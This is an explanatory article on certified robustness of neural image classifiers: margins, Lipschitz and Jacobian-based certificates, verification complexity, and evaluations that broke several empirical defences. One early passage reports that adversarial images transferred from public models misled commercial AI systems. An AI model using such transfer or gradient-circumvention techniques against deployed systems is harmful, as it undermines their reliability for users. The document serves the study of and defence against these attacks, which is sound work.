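# Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Perturbations: Large-Margin and Second-Order Methods and What They Guarantee

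## What is a robustness certificate, and why is surviving attacks not enough?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the same answer when its input is changed in a small, deliberately chosen way. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers. An image is stored as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier takes this list and returns one label from a fixed set. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the classifier returns the class with the highest logit.

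An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of these perturbations to two groups that discovered them independently more than a decade ago, one working on the security of classifiers and the other on deep image networks. The perturbations rarely occur by chance, but finding them takes little computation, and they remain a problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used a decade-old technique to compute perturbations on publicly available image models. The altered images misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, even though the attackers had no access to those systems' weights.

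The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can give very different numbers for the same perturbation, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. A popular attack budget allows each coordinate to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every coordinate changes by that much, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.031 and the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74.

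### Defences that lasted until someone tried harder

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the input along the gradient, the direction that most rapidly increases the loss, which is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label. If the total change exceeds the allowed perturbation size, PGD brings the input back within that limit. It then repeats the process. The obvious way to test a defence is to run PGD against it and count how many inputs the classifier still gets right.

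Some defences have survived the attacks they were first tested against and later been broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without proofs of robustness that had been accepted at that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Seven seemed robust because attacks could not use their gradients. Some put a clean-up step with no usable derivative in front of the network. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed with every draw, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. A defence can do any of these things without removing a single adversarial perturbation. Athalye and colleagues attacked the clean-up defences by running the step as usual but computing the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, which is nearly true because the step is meant to return almost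 the same image. They attacked the randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

An evaluation six years later had a similar result. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) tested a defence that feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from its inner layers. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the defence kept about 62% accuracy against AutoAttack, a widely used set of ready-made attacks. A long run of PGD lowered this to 54%. The rule for combining predictions was hiding the gradient, so the attackers computed perturbations on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead, then applied them to the original, which lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it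 to 28%, and further tuning to 11%. These figures come from only 100 test images, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the total drop is far larger than that.

The attackers also had to correct their note, because one of the defence's designers found a bug in the first version that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. For the corrected version, they saved the perturbed images to disk and checked them with a separate program. Anyone can check a successful attack this way, but a failed attack produces nothing comparable to check.

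The same pattern appears in newer systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests low-compute transformations of the page images that AI agents read. With two of them, including JPEG compression, accuracy was about 40% when the attacker did not know about the transformation, but only 8% and 12% when the attacker did.

Surviving attacks is some evidence of robustness, but not proof. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs found by an attack such as PGD, was one of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not depend on hidden gradients, and the leading version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) identifies a weakness in this method. The attack may not find the worst perturbation, so the loss that training reduces is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The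 network appears to do well on inputs where the attack does badly, and training can drift towards networks with more of these inputs. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so showing that a defence works requires showing that no attack can succeed.

### Three radii in a fixed order

A certificate is meant to show exactly that, up to a stated size of perturbation. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, define a robustness certificate as the distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary, or a lower bound on that distance. The decision boundary is the set of points where the winning class changes. The distance itself is the classification margin. Any proven lower bound on it, at one particular input, is a certified radius. A successful attack gives a bound from the other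 side, since it exhibits a point across the boundary, and the boundary can be no further away than that. So, in any one norm,

certified radius ≤ classification margin ≤ size of any successful attack.

A better proof raises the lower bound on the margin, and a better attack lowers the upper bound. Neither changes the margin itself, which is a property of the trained network.

The same ordering holds over a whole test set. Certified accuracy at a given size is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least that size. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after a given set of attacks. The true robust accuracy lies between them. In the 2024 case, 62% and 11% were both valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the mistake was to read the 62% as an estimate. A certified figure is a lower bound. Raghunathan and colleagues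 trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and proved that no perturbation of at most 0.1 per pixel could push its test error above 35%. The resulting certified accuracy of 65% is well below the network's 95.8% on clean images, but no attack invented later can lower it.

Many papers use "margin" to mean the score gap, which is the winning class's logit minus the runner-up's. The score gap is measured at the network's output, whereas the classification margin is a distance between inputs. The difficulty of large-margin certificates lies in getting from the score gap to the classification margin.

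### The case where the margin is exact

For a linear classifier the step from one to the other is a single division. Suppose the classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and chooses one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is then a straight line (in higher dimensions, a flat surface), and the ℓ2 distance to it is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

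For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 5/5 = 1. The nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2), reached by moving from x in the direction opposite to w. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 50 but changes neither the decisions nor the margin, so a large score gap does not by itself guarantee robustness.

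The three radii differ in this example, where the margin is 1. An attacker who changes only the first coordinate has to move it by just over 5/3, and so finds a successful perturbation of size 1.7, which is an upper bound on the margin. Someone who knows only that no weight is larger than 4 can bound ‖w‖ by 4√2, about 5.66, and so certify a radius of 5/5.66, about 0.88, which is a lower bound. Both bounds are correct, but loose because they rely on incomplete information.

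In the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7 in this example, so the margin is about 0.71. Raghunathan and colleagues show that the underlying bound is tight, since an attacker can reach it by moving every coordinate by the full allowance in the direction that pushes the score toward the decision boundary. Tiny changes can do a lot of damage because their effects add up across coordinates. With 3,072 weights of 0.01 each, shifting every coordinate by 8/255 moves the score by 0.96, though each coordinate contributes only about 0.0003.

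Brau and colleagues use the linear case to distinguish certifiability from robustness. A linear classifier with small margins is certifiable, because anyone can compute the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but it is not robust. Conversely, a network might be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it.

### Slopes, and how fast they change

In a neural network, the gradient plays the role of w, but it varies from point to point. Suppose an input has a score gap of 2, and the gap at first shrinks by 0.5 per unit of distance along a straight line away from the input. The gap would reach zero at distance 4 if that rate held, but it may drop steeply a little further on, so this calculation certifies nothing. Raghunathan and colleagues observe that some defences produce this shape, with a gentle slope at the data points and sharp bends close by.

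If one can prove that the rate never exceeds 2, however, the gap cannot reach zero before distance 1. If one can instead prove that the rate, which starts at 0.5, grows by at most 1 per unit of distance, then the gap at distance t is at least 2 − 0.5t − 0.5t², which stays positive until t is about 1.56. Each distance is a certificate, provided its bound holds along every line through the input. Which is larger depends on the network and on how tight the bounds are.

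The general terms are versions of these for many dimensions:

- The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, in other words all the slopes at one point.
- The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a single function, such as one score gap. The size of its eigenvalues is the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes.
- The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3.
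- The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is the "never exceeds 2" of the picture. For a single matrix, with distances in ℓ2, it equals the spectral norm.

### Why not compute the margin exactly?

For small networks, one can check exactly whether an adversarial perturbation exists. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, and once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver that avoids checking most of these combinations and used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that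 the solver can still take several hours to find the smallest adversarial perturbation for one input to a network of that size.

Better engineering helps, but only so much in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. No efficient general method is known for NP-complete problems. If the inputs are limited to an ℓ∞ ball around an image and the outputs to those where another class wins, the problem is to decide whether an adversarial perturbation exists. Their proof uses small pieces of network that act as logical OR, NOT and AND to turn any formula from a standard logic problem into a network that has a suitable input exactly when the formula has a solution.

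*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies gaps in the proof. One is that the proof guesses an input and checks it without showing that the input can be written in a manageable number of digits. The paper repairs the proof by guessing the state of each ReLU instead, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. The result stands, and the paper strengthens it by showing that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

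A verifier that always settles the question is called complete, but most work on large networks has turned to incomplete verifiers, which may return "unknown". Some of these use relaxation. If a ReLU's input is known to lie between −1 and 1, the verifier replaces the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle that encloses it. At input 0 the true output is 0, while the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. The relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce and some it cannot, so if no perturbation changes the decision in the relaxed network, none does in the real one. The extra outputs can make the certified radius smaller than the true one. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds that relaxing one layer at a time can give, and the perturbations PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the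 2026 round of a regular contest for verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The other main approaches avoid tracking individual ReLUs. One bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network and compares it with the score gap. Another, randomized smoothing, classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The last approach bounds the network's curvature.

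### Two meanings of "second-order"

The term "second-order" refers to different things in two of these lines of work. In *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), it describes the attack, which is derived from the Hessian of the loss. That paper's certificate comes from random noise and uses no second derivatives. In Singla and Feizi's paper, "second-order" describes the certificate, which follows from bounds on the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the score gap.

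Other papers also use "second-order" and related terms inconsistently. The bibliography of *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, lists a paper on "second-order certificates" for randomized smoothing. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls certificates based on curvature "first-order" and those based on a Lipschitz constant "zeroth-order", apparently counting the derivatives evaluated at the input rather than those bounded. Checking which quantity a paper bounds, and whether the bound serves a proof or an attack, is safer than relying on these labels.

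## How does a large margin become a guaranteed radius?

Turning a score gap into a certified radius requires a limit on how fast the gap can shrink, whichever direction the input moves. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) derived such limits from the Jacobian for deep networks of many designs. Its goal was to explain why large networks do well on data outside their training set, not to certify robustness. But the explanation needs a lower bound on the margin at each training example, and such a bound is a certified radius.

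### The slope averaged along a line

Suppose the input moves in a straight line from x to x′. At every point on the way, the Jacobian J holds the slopes of all the network's outputs. Theorem 3 of the paper is the equation

f(x′) − f(x) = J̄ (x′ − x),

where f is the network's vector of outputs and J̄ is the Jacobian averaged over the line segment. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied to several functions at once. A single ReLU makes it easy to check. Between −1 and 3 its slope is 0 for the first quarter of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.75. The input changes by 4, and 0.75 × 4 = 3 is the change in the output. The equation is exact, and it takes in any sharp bends between x and x′, which the gradient at x alone would miss.

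The next step gives up some of this exactness. An average of matrices cannot stretch a vector by more than the largest spectral norm among them, so

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ (largest ‖J‖ on the segment) × ‖x′ − x‖.

This limits the movement of the whole output vector, while the decision depends only on the gap between the winning class and each rival. Suppose the output vector moves by a length ℓ. The fastest way to close a gap is to lower the winner's output by ℓ/√2, raise the rival's by ℓ/√2 and leave the others alone, which shrinks the gap by √2·ℓ. At the nearest point of the decision boundary, the gap to some rival has fallen to zero. The distance to that point is the margin, so √2 × (largest ‖J‖) × margin must be at least as large as the gap at x. Rearranging gives

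margin ≥ gap / (√2 · sup‖J‖),

where sup, short for supremum, means the largest value over some region that contains the segment. The rival at the nearest boundary need not be the runner-up. Any other rival starts at least as far behind, though, so using the runner-up's gap is safe.

### A factor of two

Theorem 4 in Sokolić and colleagues' paper has a different constant. They define the score of an example as the gap multiplied by √2, and the theorem gives a margin of at least this score divided by sup‖J‖. In the proof, they write the score as v·f(x), with v = √2(e_i − e_j), where e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. They then treat v as having length 1. But e_i − e_j has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so its length is √2 and the length of v is 2. A unit vector requires dividing e_i − e_j by √2 instead of multiplying, so the stated lower bound on the margin is twice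 what the proof supports.

A network with two inputs, two classes and f(x) = x shows the error. It predicts the class with the larger coordinate. At x = (1, 0) the gap is 1, and the Jacobian is the identity matrix, with spectral norm 1. The nearest point on the decision boundary, where the two coordinates are equal, is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707. The paper's formula gives a radius of 1.414, but the input (0.4, 0.6) is only 0.85 away from x and belongs to the other class. Dividing the gap by √2 gives 0.707, the correct distance.

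*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in August 2017. Princeton University's catalogue entry for it mentions no correction, though such an entry would not necessarily mention one. The same error appears in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, which considers networks whose Jacobian norm never exceeds 1 and treats the gap times √2 as their margin. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) correctly divides the gap by √2 times a norm of the Jacobian. However, it evaluates the Jacobian only at x, so its formula approximates the margin and certifies nothing.

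The original paper also contains a smaller mistake. Its conditions for reaching a margin γ require the Jacobian norm to stay below the score times γ, but the theorem implies a bound of the score divided by γ. Neither mistake affects the paper's qualitative conclusion that a small Jacobian norm and a large score gap make for a large margin, but a factor of two is a serious error in a certificate because a certificate consists of a number.

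### The standard Lipschitz certificate

With the constant corrected, the result agrees with the certificate that most later work uses. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that if L is at least as large as the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, then no perturbation smaller than

gap / (√2 · L)

can change the decision. They start from the definition of the Lipschitz constant and need no Jacobian, but the √2 enters for the same reason, since an attacker can push two outputs in opposite directions at once. Brau and colleagues give the version for any ℓp norm, in which 2^(1/q) replaces √2, with q fixed by 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the ℓ∞ norm q is 1 and the divisor becomes 2L, because the winner can fall by L and the rival can rise by L for each unit of input change. L then has to be the Lipschitz constant for distances in ℓ∞. For f(x) = x at (1, 0), this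 gives a radius of 0.5, which is again exact.

The certificate requires only the two highest outputs and a value for L, but it is difficult to find an L that is both valid and small.

### Four bounds on the slope

Theorem 4 gives four bounds on the slope, each looser than the one before. In the corrected version, each bound replaces sup‖J‖ in the formula above.

| Bound on the slope | Computable? |
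|---|---|
| Largest ‖J‖ in the ball around x whose radius is the margin | No, because the margin is the unknown |
| Largest ‖J‖ over the whole input region | Only for small networks |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | Yes, once for each network |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | Yes, with almost no work |

The input region is the smallest convex set that contains all possible inputs. For images, this is every combination of pixel values between 0 and 1. Considering only this region certifies perturbed inputs that stay inside it, which is enough for images because pixels can take no other values. But finding the largest ‖J‖ over the region is hard for a network of any size. The largest value found by trying many inputs may be below the true maximum, and dividing the margin by it would then give too large a radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues reject such estimates as a basis for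 certification.

The product of the layers' spectral norms gives a bound without this search. At any input, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is a product of the weight matrices and, between them, diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that mark which ReLUs are active. The diagonal matrices cannot lengthen a vector, and a product of matrices lengthens a vector by at most the product of their spectral norms. The bound therefore holds at every input, and computing it requires only the spectral norm of each layer.

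Power iteration is the usual way to estimate a layer's spectral norm. It multiplies a random vector by the layer's matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats, so that the vector turns towards the direction the layer stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a certificate also needs an allowance for the remaining error. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive an allowance that is sufficient with a probability of at least about 20% for a single random start. Taking the largest result from 128 starts lowers the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion. A full singular value decomposition gives the norm without this uncertainty but takes more computation.

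A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights across an image, so each pixel enters the calculation at several positions of the grid. The layer's norm can therefore be larger than the norm of the grid arranged as a matrix. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that it is at most √n times as large, where n is the largest number of positions at which one pixel enters. For a 5 × 5 grid that moves one pixel at a time, n is 25, so using the grid's norm in place of the layer's could overstate the certified radius by up to a factor of 5 for that layer.

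The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid bound but often far too large, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and triples the second. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply every vector by 1.5. Shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, raise the bound further. If the block has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum has a bound of 2, and ten such blocks in a row have a bound of 1,024.

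The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm and can be much larger, because it combines the stretching in all directions, while the spectral norm measures only the largest stretch. Sokolić and colleagues illustrate this with square matrices whose rows are orthonormal (of length 1 and perpendicular to one another). Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is the square root of its width. A layer of width 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, has a Frobenius norm of 28. For four such layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is 28⁴ = 614,656. With a score gap of 10, the spectral product gives a certified radius of 7.07. The Frobenius product gives a radius of about 0.00001, which is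 hundreds of times smaller than a change of one grey level in one pixel.

Sokolić and colleagues allow the network to end in a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, so that the gap becomes a difference between two probabilities. In the two product bounds, they bound the spectral norm of the softmax by 1. Without rounding, the same calculation gives at most 2p(1 − p) for a class with probability p, which never exceeds 1/2. This extra factor of two cancels the error in the constant, so the product bounds are correct as published for networks that end in a softmax. The bounds that use the Jacobian's actual norm don't have this extra factor and still need the correction.

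It is better to compute the certificate from the logits, before the softmax, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. The softmax doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it reduces every gap between scores to less than 1. In a two-class network with f(x) = x and a logit gap of 10, the logits give a certificate of 7.07, which is the true margin. Using the probabilities and the softmax's Lipschitz bound of 1/2 gives about 1.41.

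### Removing the margin from its own bound

The tightest of the four bounds looks unusable because it requires the largest ‖J‖ within an unknown distance. Sokolić and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the margin. They use this bound only to justify keeping the Jacobian small near the training examples, which they do with a penalty during training.

It becomes a certificate if one guesses a radius and tests it. Choose a radius r, find an upper bound on ‖J‖ in the ball of radius r around x, and check whether

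r · sup‖J‖ ≤ gap / √2.

If the check succeeds, the margin is at least r. Suppose it were smaller. Then the ball with the margin as its radius would lie inside the ball of radius r, so the largest ‖J‖ in it would be no greater than the largest in the ball of radius r. The tightest bound would then put the margin at r or more, which is a contradiction. If the check fails, the margin may or may not be at least r, and one can try again with a smaller r.

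In the previous section's example, the gap at x was 2, and its slope started at 0.5 and grew by at most 1 per unit of distance, so within a distance r the slope is at most 0.5 + r. These are slopes of the gap itself, so the check doesn't need the √2 factor and becomes r(0.5 + r) ≤ 2, which holds up to r ≈ 1.19. Bounding the slope by 2 everywhere gave a radius of 1, and tracking the slope's growth along the path gave 1.56. The new radius lies between them because the check ignores steep slopes far from x but assumes the steepest slope in the ball applies along the whole path.

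### One rival at a time

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, build this choice of radius into their theorem. They also tighten the bound by limiting the change in the difference between the winning output f_c and each rival f_j, rather than the movement of all the outputs together. For a given R, they divide the gap f_c − f_j at x by the largest value of ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖ in the ball of radius R around x, where ∇ is the gradient. The certified radius is the smallest of these quotients over all rivals, capped at R because the slope bound does not hold outside the ball. Every choice of R gives a valid certified radius. A larger R raises the cap but may include steeper slopes, which shrink the quotients, so they use a binary search to find the R that gives the largest certified radius.

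For ℓ2 perturbations, ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖ is never more than √2‖J‖, so Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is at least as good as the corrected local bound of Sokolić and colleagues. It can be much better when the outputs share a term. For example, suppose a linear classifier has outputs 3x₁ and 3x₁ + x₂. The shared term 3x₁ doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the sign of x₂, so the input (0, −1) lies at distance 1 from the boundary. The difference between the outputs has slope 1, so Hein and Andriushchenko's bound gives exactly 1. The spectral norm of the Jacobian is about 4.3, mostly because of the shared term, so the formula with √2‖J‖ certifies only 0.16. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is exact for every linear classifier, in any ℓp norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the same idea with a global constant. They bound the slope of everything before the last layer and multiply that bound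 by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

The theorem still requires the largest gradient difference over a ball. Hein and Andriushchenko bound it for networks with one hidden layer, using a smooth version of the ReLU. Within distance R of x, the input to each hidden unit can change by at most R times the length of that unit's weight vector, which gives an upper and a lower limit on the unit's slope. To bound the gradient difference, they use whichever limit makes each term of the sum largest. The method extends to deeper networks in principle, but it must then treat almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation grows quickly.

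They compared the resulting radii with those from a global constant on networks with 1,024 hidden units. With no special training, the global radius averaged 0.69 times the local one on MNIST and 0.22 times on CIFAR-10. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, the CIFAR-10 ratio was 0.13. The global radius was smaller in every setting they tried, and they concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. More generally, they argued that an ideal robust classifier has almost constant outputs within each class and changes sharply between classes, so its global constant reflects only the sharp changes.

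### Where the radius gets lost

Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest a different cause. For a small network trained in the ordinary way on 28 × 28 images, they split the gap between the certified radius and the size of the perturbations found by the DeepFool attack into three factors. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

- The global constant they computed from the layers was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere.
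- The steepest slope anywhere was 1.13 times the steepest slope near the input.
- DeepFool's perturbation was 1.82 times the radius that the local slope would give.

The product of these is about 82, close to the ratio between the reported medians. The median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one grey level in nine pixels, while DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.97. The split is approximate, since the search may have missed steeper slopes and a better attack might have found smaller perturbations. Even so, almost all of the loss came from multiplying the layers' constants, and very little from using one constant for the whole input space.

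The two findings are compatible. Hein and Andriushchenko's global constant is itself the product of the hidden layer's spectral norm and the length of a difference between output weights, so their ratio combines the loss from multiplying with the loss from ignoring where the input lies. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured these two losses separately. The networks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

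The argument about ideal classifiers is also weaker than it looks, because a classifier's decisions do not determine how steep its outputs are. For any two-class boundary, the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its sign reproduces every decision. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network's output difference equals this function, the certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, but using a global Lipschitz constant does not rule them out, and much later work builds networks to have a small, known Lipschitz constant.

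## Does penalising the Jacobian make a network provably robust?

Penalising the Jacobian means adding its size at the training examples to the loss, so that training favours networks whose outputs change slowly there. Sokolić and colleagues used such a penalty to reduce generalisation error, the difference between a classifier's error rate on its training examples and its expected error rate on new examples from the same source. Other researchers later used the penalty as a defence. It makes many networks harder to attack, but it gives no guarantee of how large a perturbation they can withstand.

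### From margins to generalisation

In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2012) call a learning algorithm robust if one can divide all possible labelled examples into K cells so that a training example and any other example in its cell have nearly the same loss. This definition does not involve perturbations.

A large classification margin gives such a division. If every training example has a margin of more than γ, we can cover the set of possible inputs with balls of radius γ/2 and divide each ball into cells by class label. Two inputs in one ball are at most γ apart, so a new example in the same cell as a training example lies within that example's margin. The classifier therefore gives both the same class, which is correct because they also share a label. It can err only on examples whose cell contains no training example.

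The number of cells depends on the covering number, the smallest number of balls that cover the inputs. Sokolić and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a smooth surface of k dimensions, where k may be far smaller than the number of pixels. At most (C_M/ρ)^k balls of radius ρ then suffice, where the constant C_M reflects the size and shape of the surface. With N classes, this makes K = N(2C_M/γ)^k cells. Corollary 3 of the paper follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

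generalisation error ≤ √(2 ln 2 · N · (2C_M/γ)^k / m) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

The network's depth and width affect this formula only through γ. Sokolić and colleagues contrast it with an earlier bound by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, which doubles with every added layer even if the product of the layers' Frobenius norms stays the same. Deeper networks often generalise better in practice, so a bound without this doubling matches observations more closely.

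The bound is numerically weak, however. With 10 classes, 50,000 training examples, a surface of 10 dimensions and C_M/γ = 1, there are 10,240 cells, about one for every five examples. The first term is then 0.53, and the second adds only 0.01 for δ = 0.05, so the bound allows a network with no training errors to be wrong on about half of all new examples. If the margin is half as large, so that C_M/γ = 2, the number of cells rises to about 10.5 million and the first term to 17, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Doubling the dimension to 20 instead has the same effect.

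This sensitivity also magnifies the factor-of-two error in the paper's Jacobian-based margin bounds. Halving γ multiplies the first term by 2^(k/2), which is 32 in this example. The result gives a reason to expect larger margins to help, but not a usable estimate of the error.

### The penalty and its cost

Sokolić and colleagues implement the penalty by adding a multiple of

(1/m) Σ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F²

to the loss. This is the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The theory calls for the spectral norm, but its derivative requires a singular value decomposition for every example. Keeping the Frobenius norm small keeps the spectral norm small too.

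*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) traces the idea to Drucker and LeCun, who penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in the early 1990s to improve generalisation. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the whole Jacobian as a defence, but found that this took too much computation, so they penalised each layer separately.

The time needed to compute the penalty grows with the number of classes, because each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of one output and needs its own backward pass through the network. On MNIST, with ten classes, the full penalty increased the time per batch tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.030 seconds. For larger problems, Sokolić and colleagues use a per-layer form, in which they choose one output at random for each example and penalise its gradient with respect to a layer's input, without accounting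 for how the earlier layers produced that input. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, this increased the time per batch by a factor of 1.58.

A random projection makes it possible to estimate even the full penalty with little computation. If J has C rows and v is a random vector of length 1, then C times the average squared length of vJ equals ‖J‖_F². For a matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the squared length of vJ ranges from 9 to 16 and averages 12.5. Doubling that average gives 25 = 3² + 4². A single random v per example gives a noisy estimate from one extra backward pass, and the noise largely averages out over a batch. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, found that this shortcut did not reduce accuracy on 2,000 MNIST examples, and that penalising the Jacobian of the logits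 worked slightly better than penalising that of the probabilities. Hoffman and colleagues found that training took about 1.3 times as long as normal on MNIST and at most about twice as long elsewhere.

### What the penalty did for accuracy

Sokolić and colleagues measured accuracy on unperturbed test images. The gains were largest when training data were scarce. For MNIST, the table compares the Jacobian penalty with weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of the weights. The first CIFAR-10 network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, and was trained with and without the Jacobian penalty. The second is a residual network, which has shortcut connections, and uses the per-layer form of the penalty.

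| Data and network | Training examples | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10, batch-normalised | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% |
| CIFAR-10, batch-normalised | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 2,500 | 55.69% | 62.79% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 50,000, augmented | 93.34% | 94.32% |

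On ImageNet, the penalty cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 61.53 to 23.83 percentage points. But about 30 points of that 38-point reduction came from lower training accuracy, which fell from 89.82% to 59.52%, while test accuracy rose from 28.29% to 35.69%. With data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images, the penalty reduced the gap only from 13.14 to 12.03 points and raised test accuracy from 46.75% to 47.51%. So augmentation had already provided most of the benefit the penalty could. The theory also doesn't cover these ImageNet networks, because Corollary 3 requires a positive margin at every training example and they misclassified between 10% and 40% of theirs.

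The penalty helped little when the test data came from a different source. With it, a network trained on 50,000 hand-gesture images reached 97.54% accuracy for people it had seen in training and 46.78% for new people, compared with 97.18% and 45.12% without it. The bound assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, so it doesn't cover new people or an attacker's images.

### Why a small slope at one point certifies nothing

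The paper reports no attack and no certified radius, and the penalty does not guarantee one. Certifying a test image requires an upper limit on the network's slopes throughout a ball around that image. The penalty lowers the average squared slope at the training images, so slopes can still be large at some of those images and at other points.

Even a proven margin at a training image only partly carries over to test images. If the training image has margin γ, a test image at distance d from it has a guaranteed margin of γ − d, which falls to zero as d approaches γ. This is enough for the generalisation argument, which needs the test image to be on the correct side of the boundary but doesn't need it to be far from the boundary.

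Slopes at training images can also fail to predict slopes at test images. Sokolić and colleagues trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST examples, with normalised weights and without the Jacobian penalty. As they added layers, the largest Jacobian norm on the training set fell, but the largest on the test set rose.

A small penalty at an image does not rule out a steep drop in the score gap nearby. Suppose that in some direction, the gap at distance t from the image is 1 − 100·max(0, t − 0.01), which a network can compute with one ReLU. The slope in that direction is zero at the image, so it adds nothing to the penalty, yet the decision boundary is only 0.02 away.

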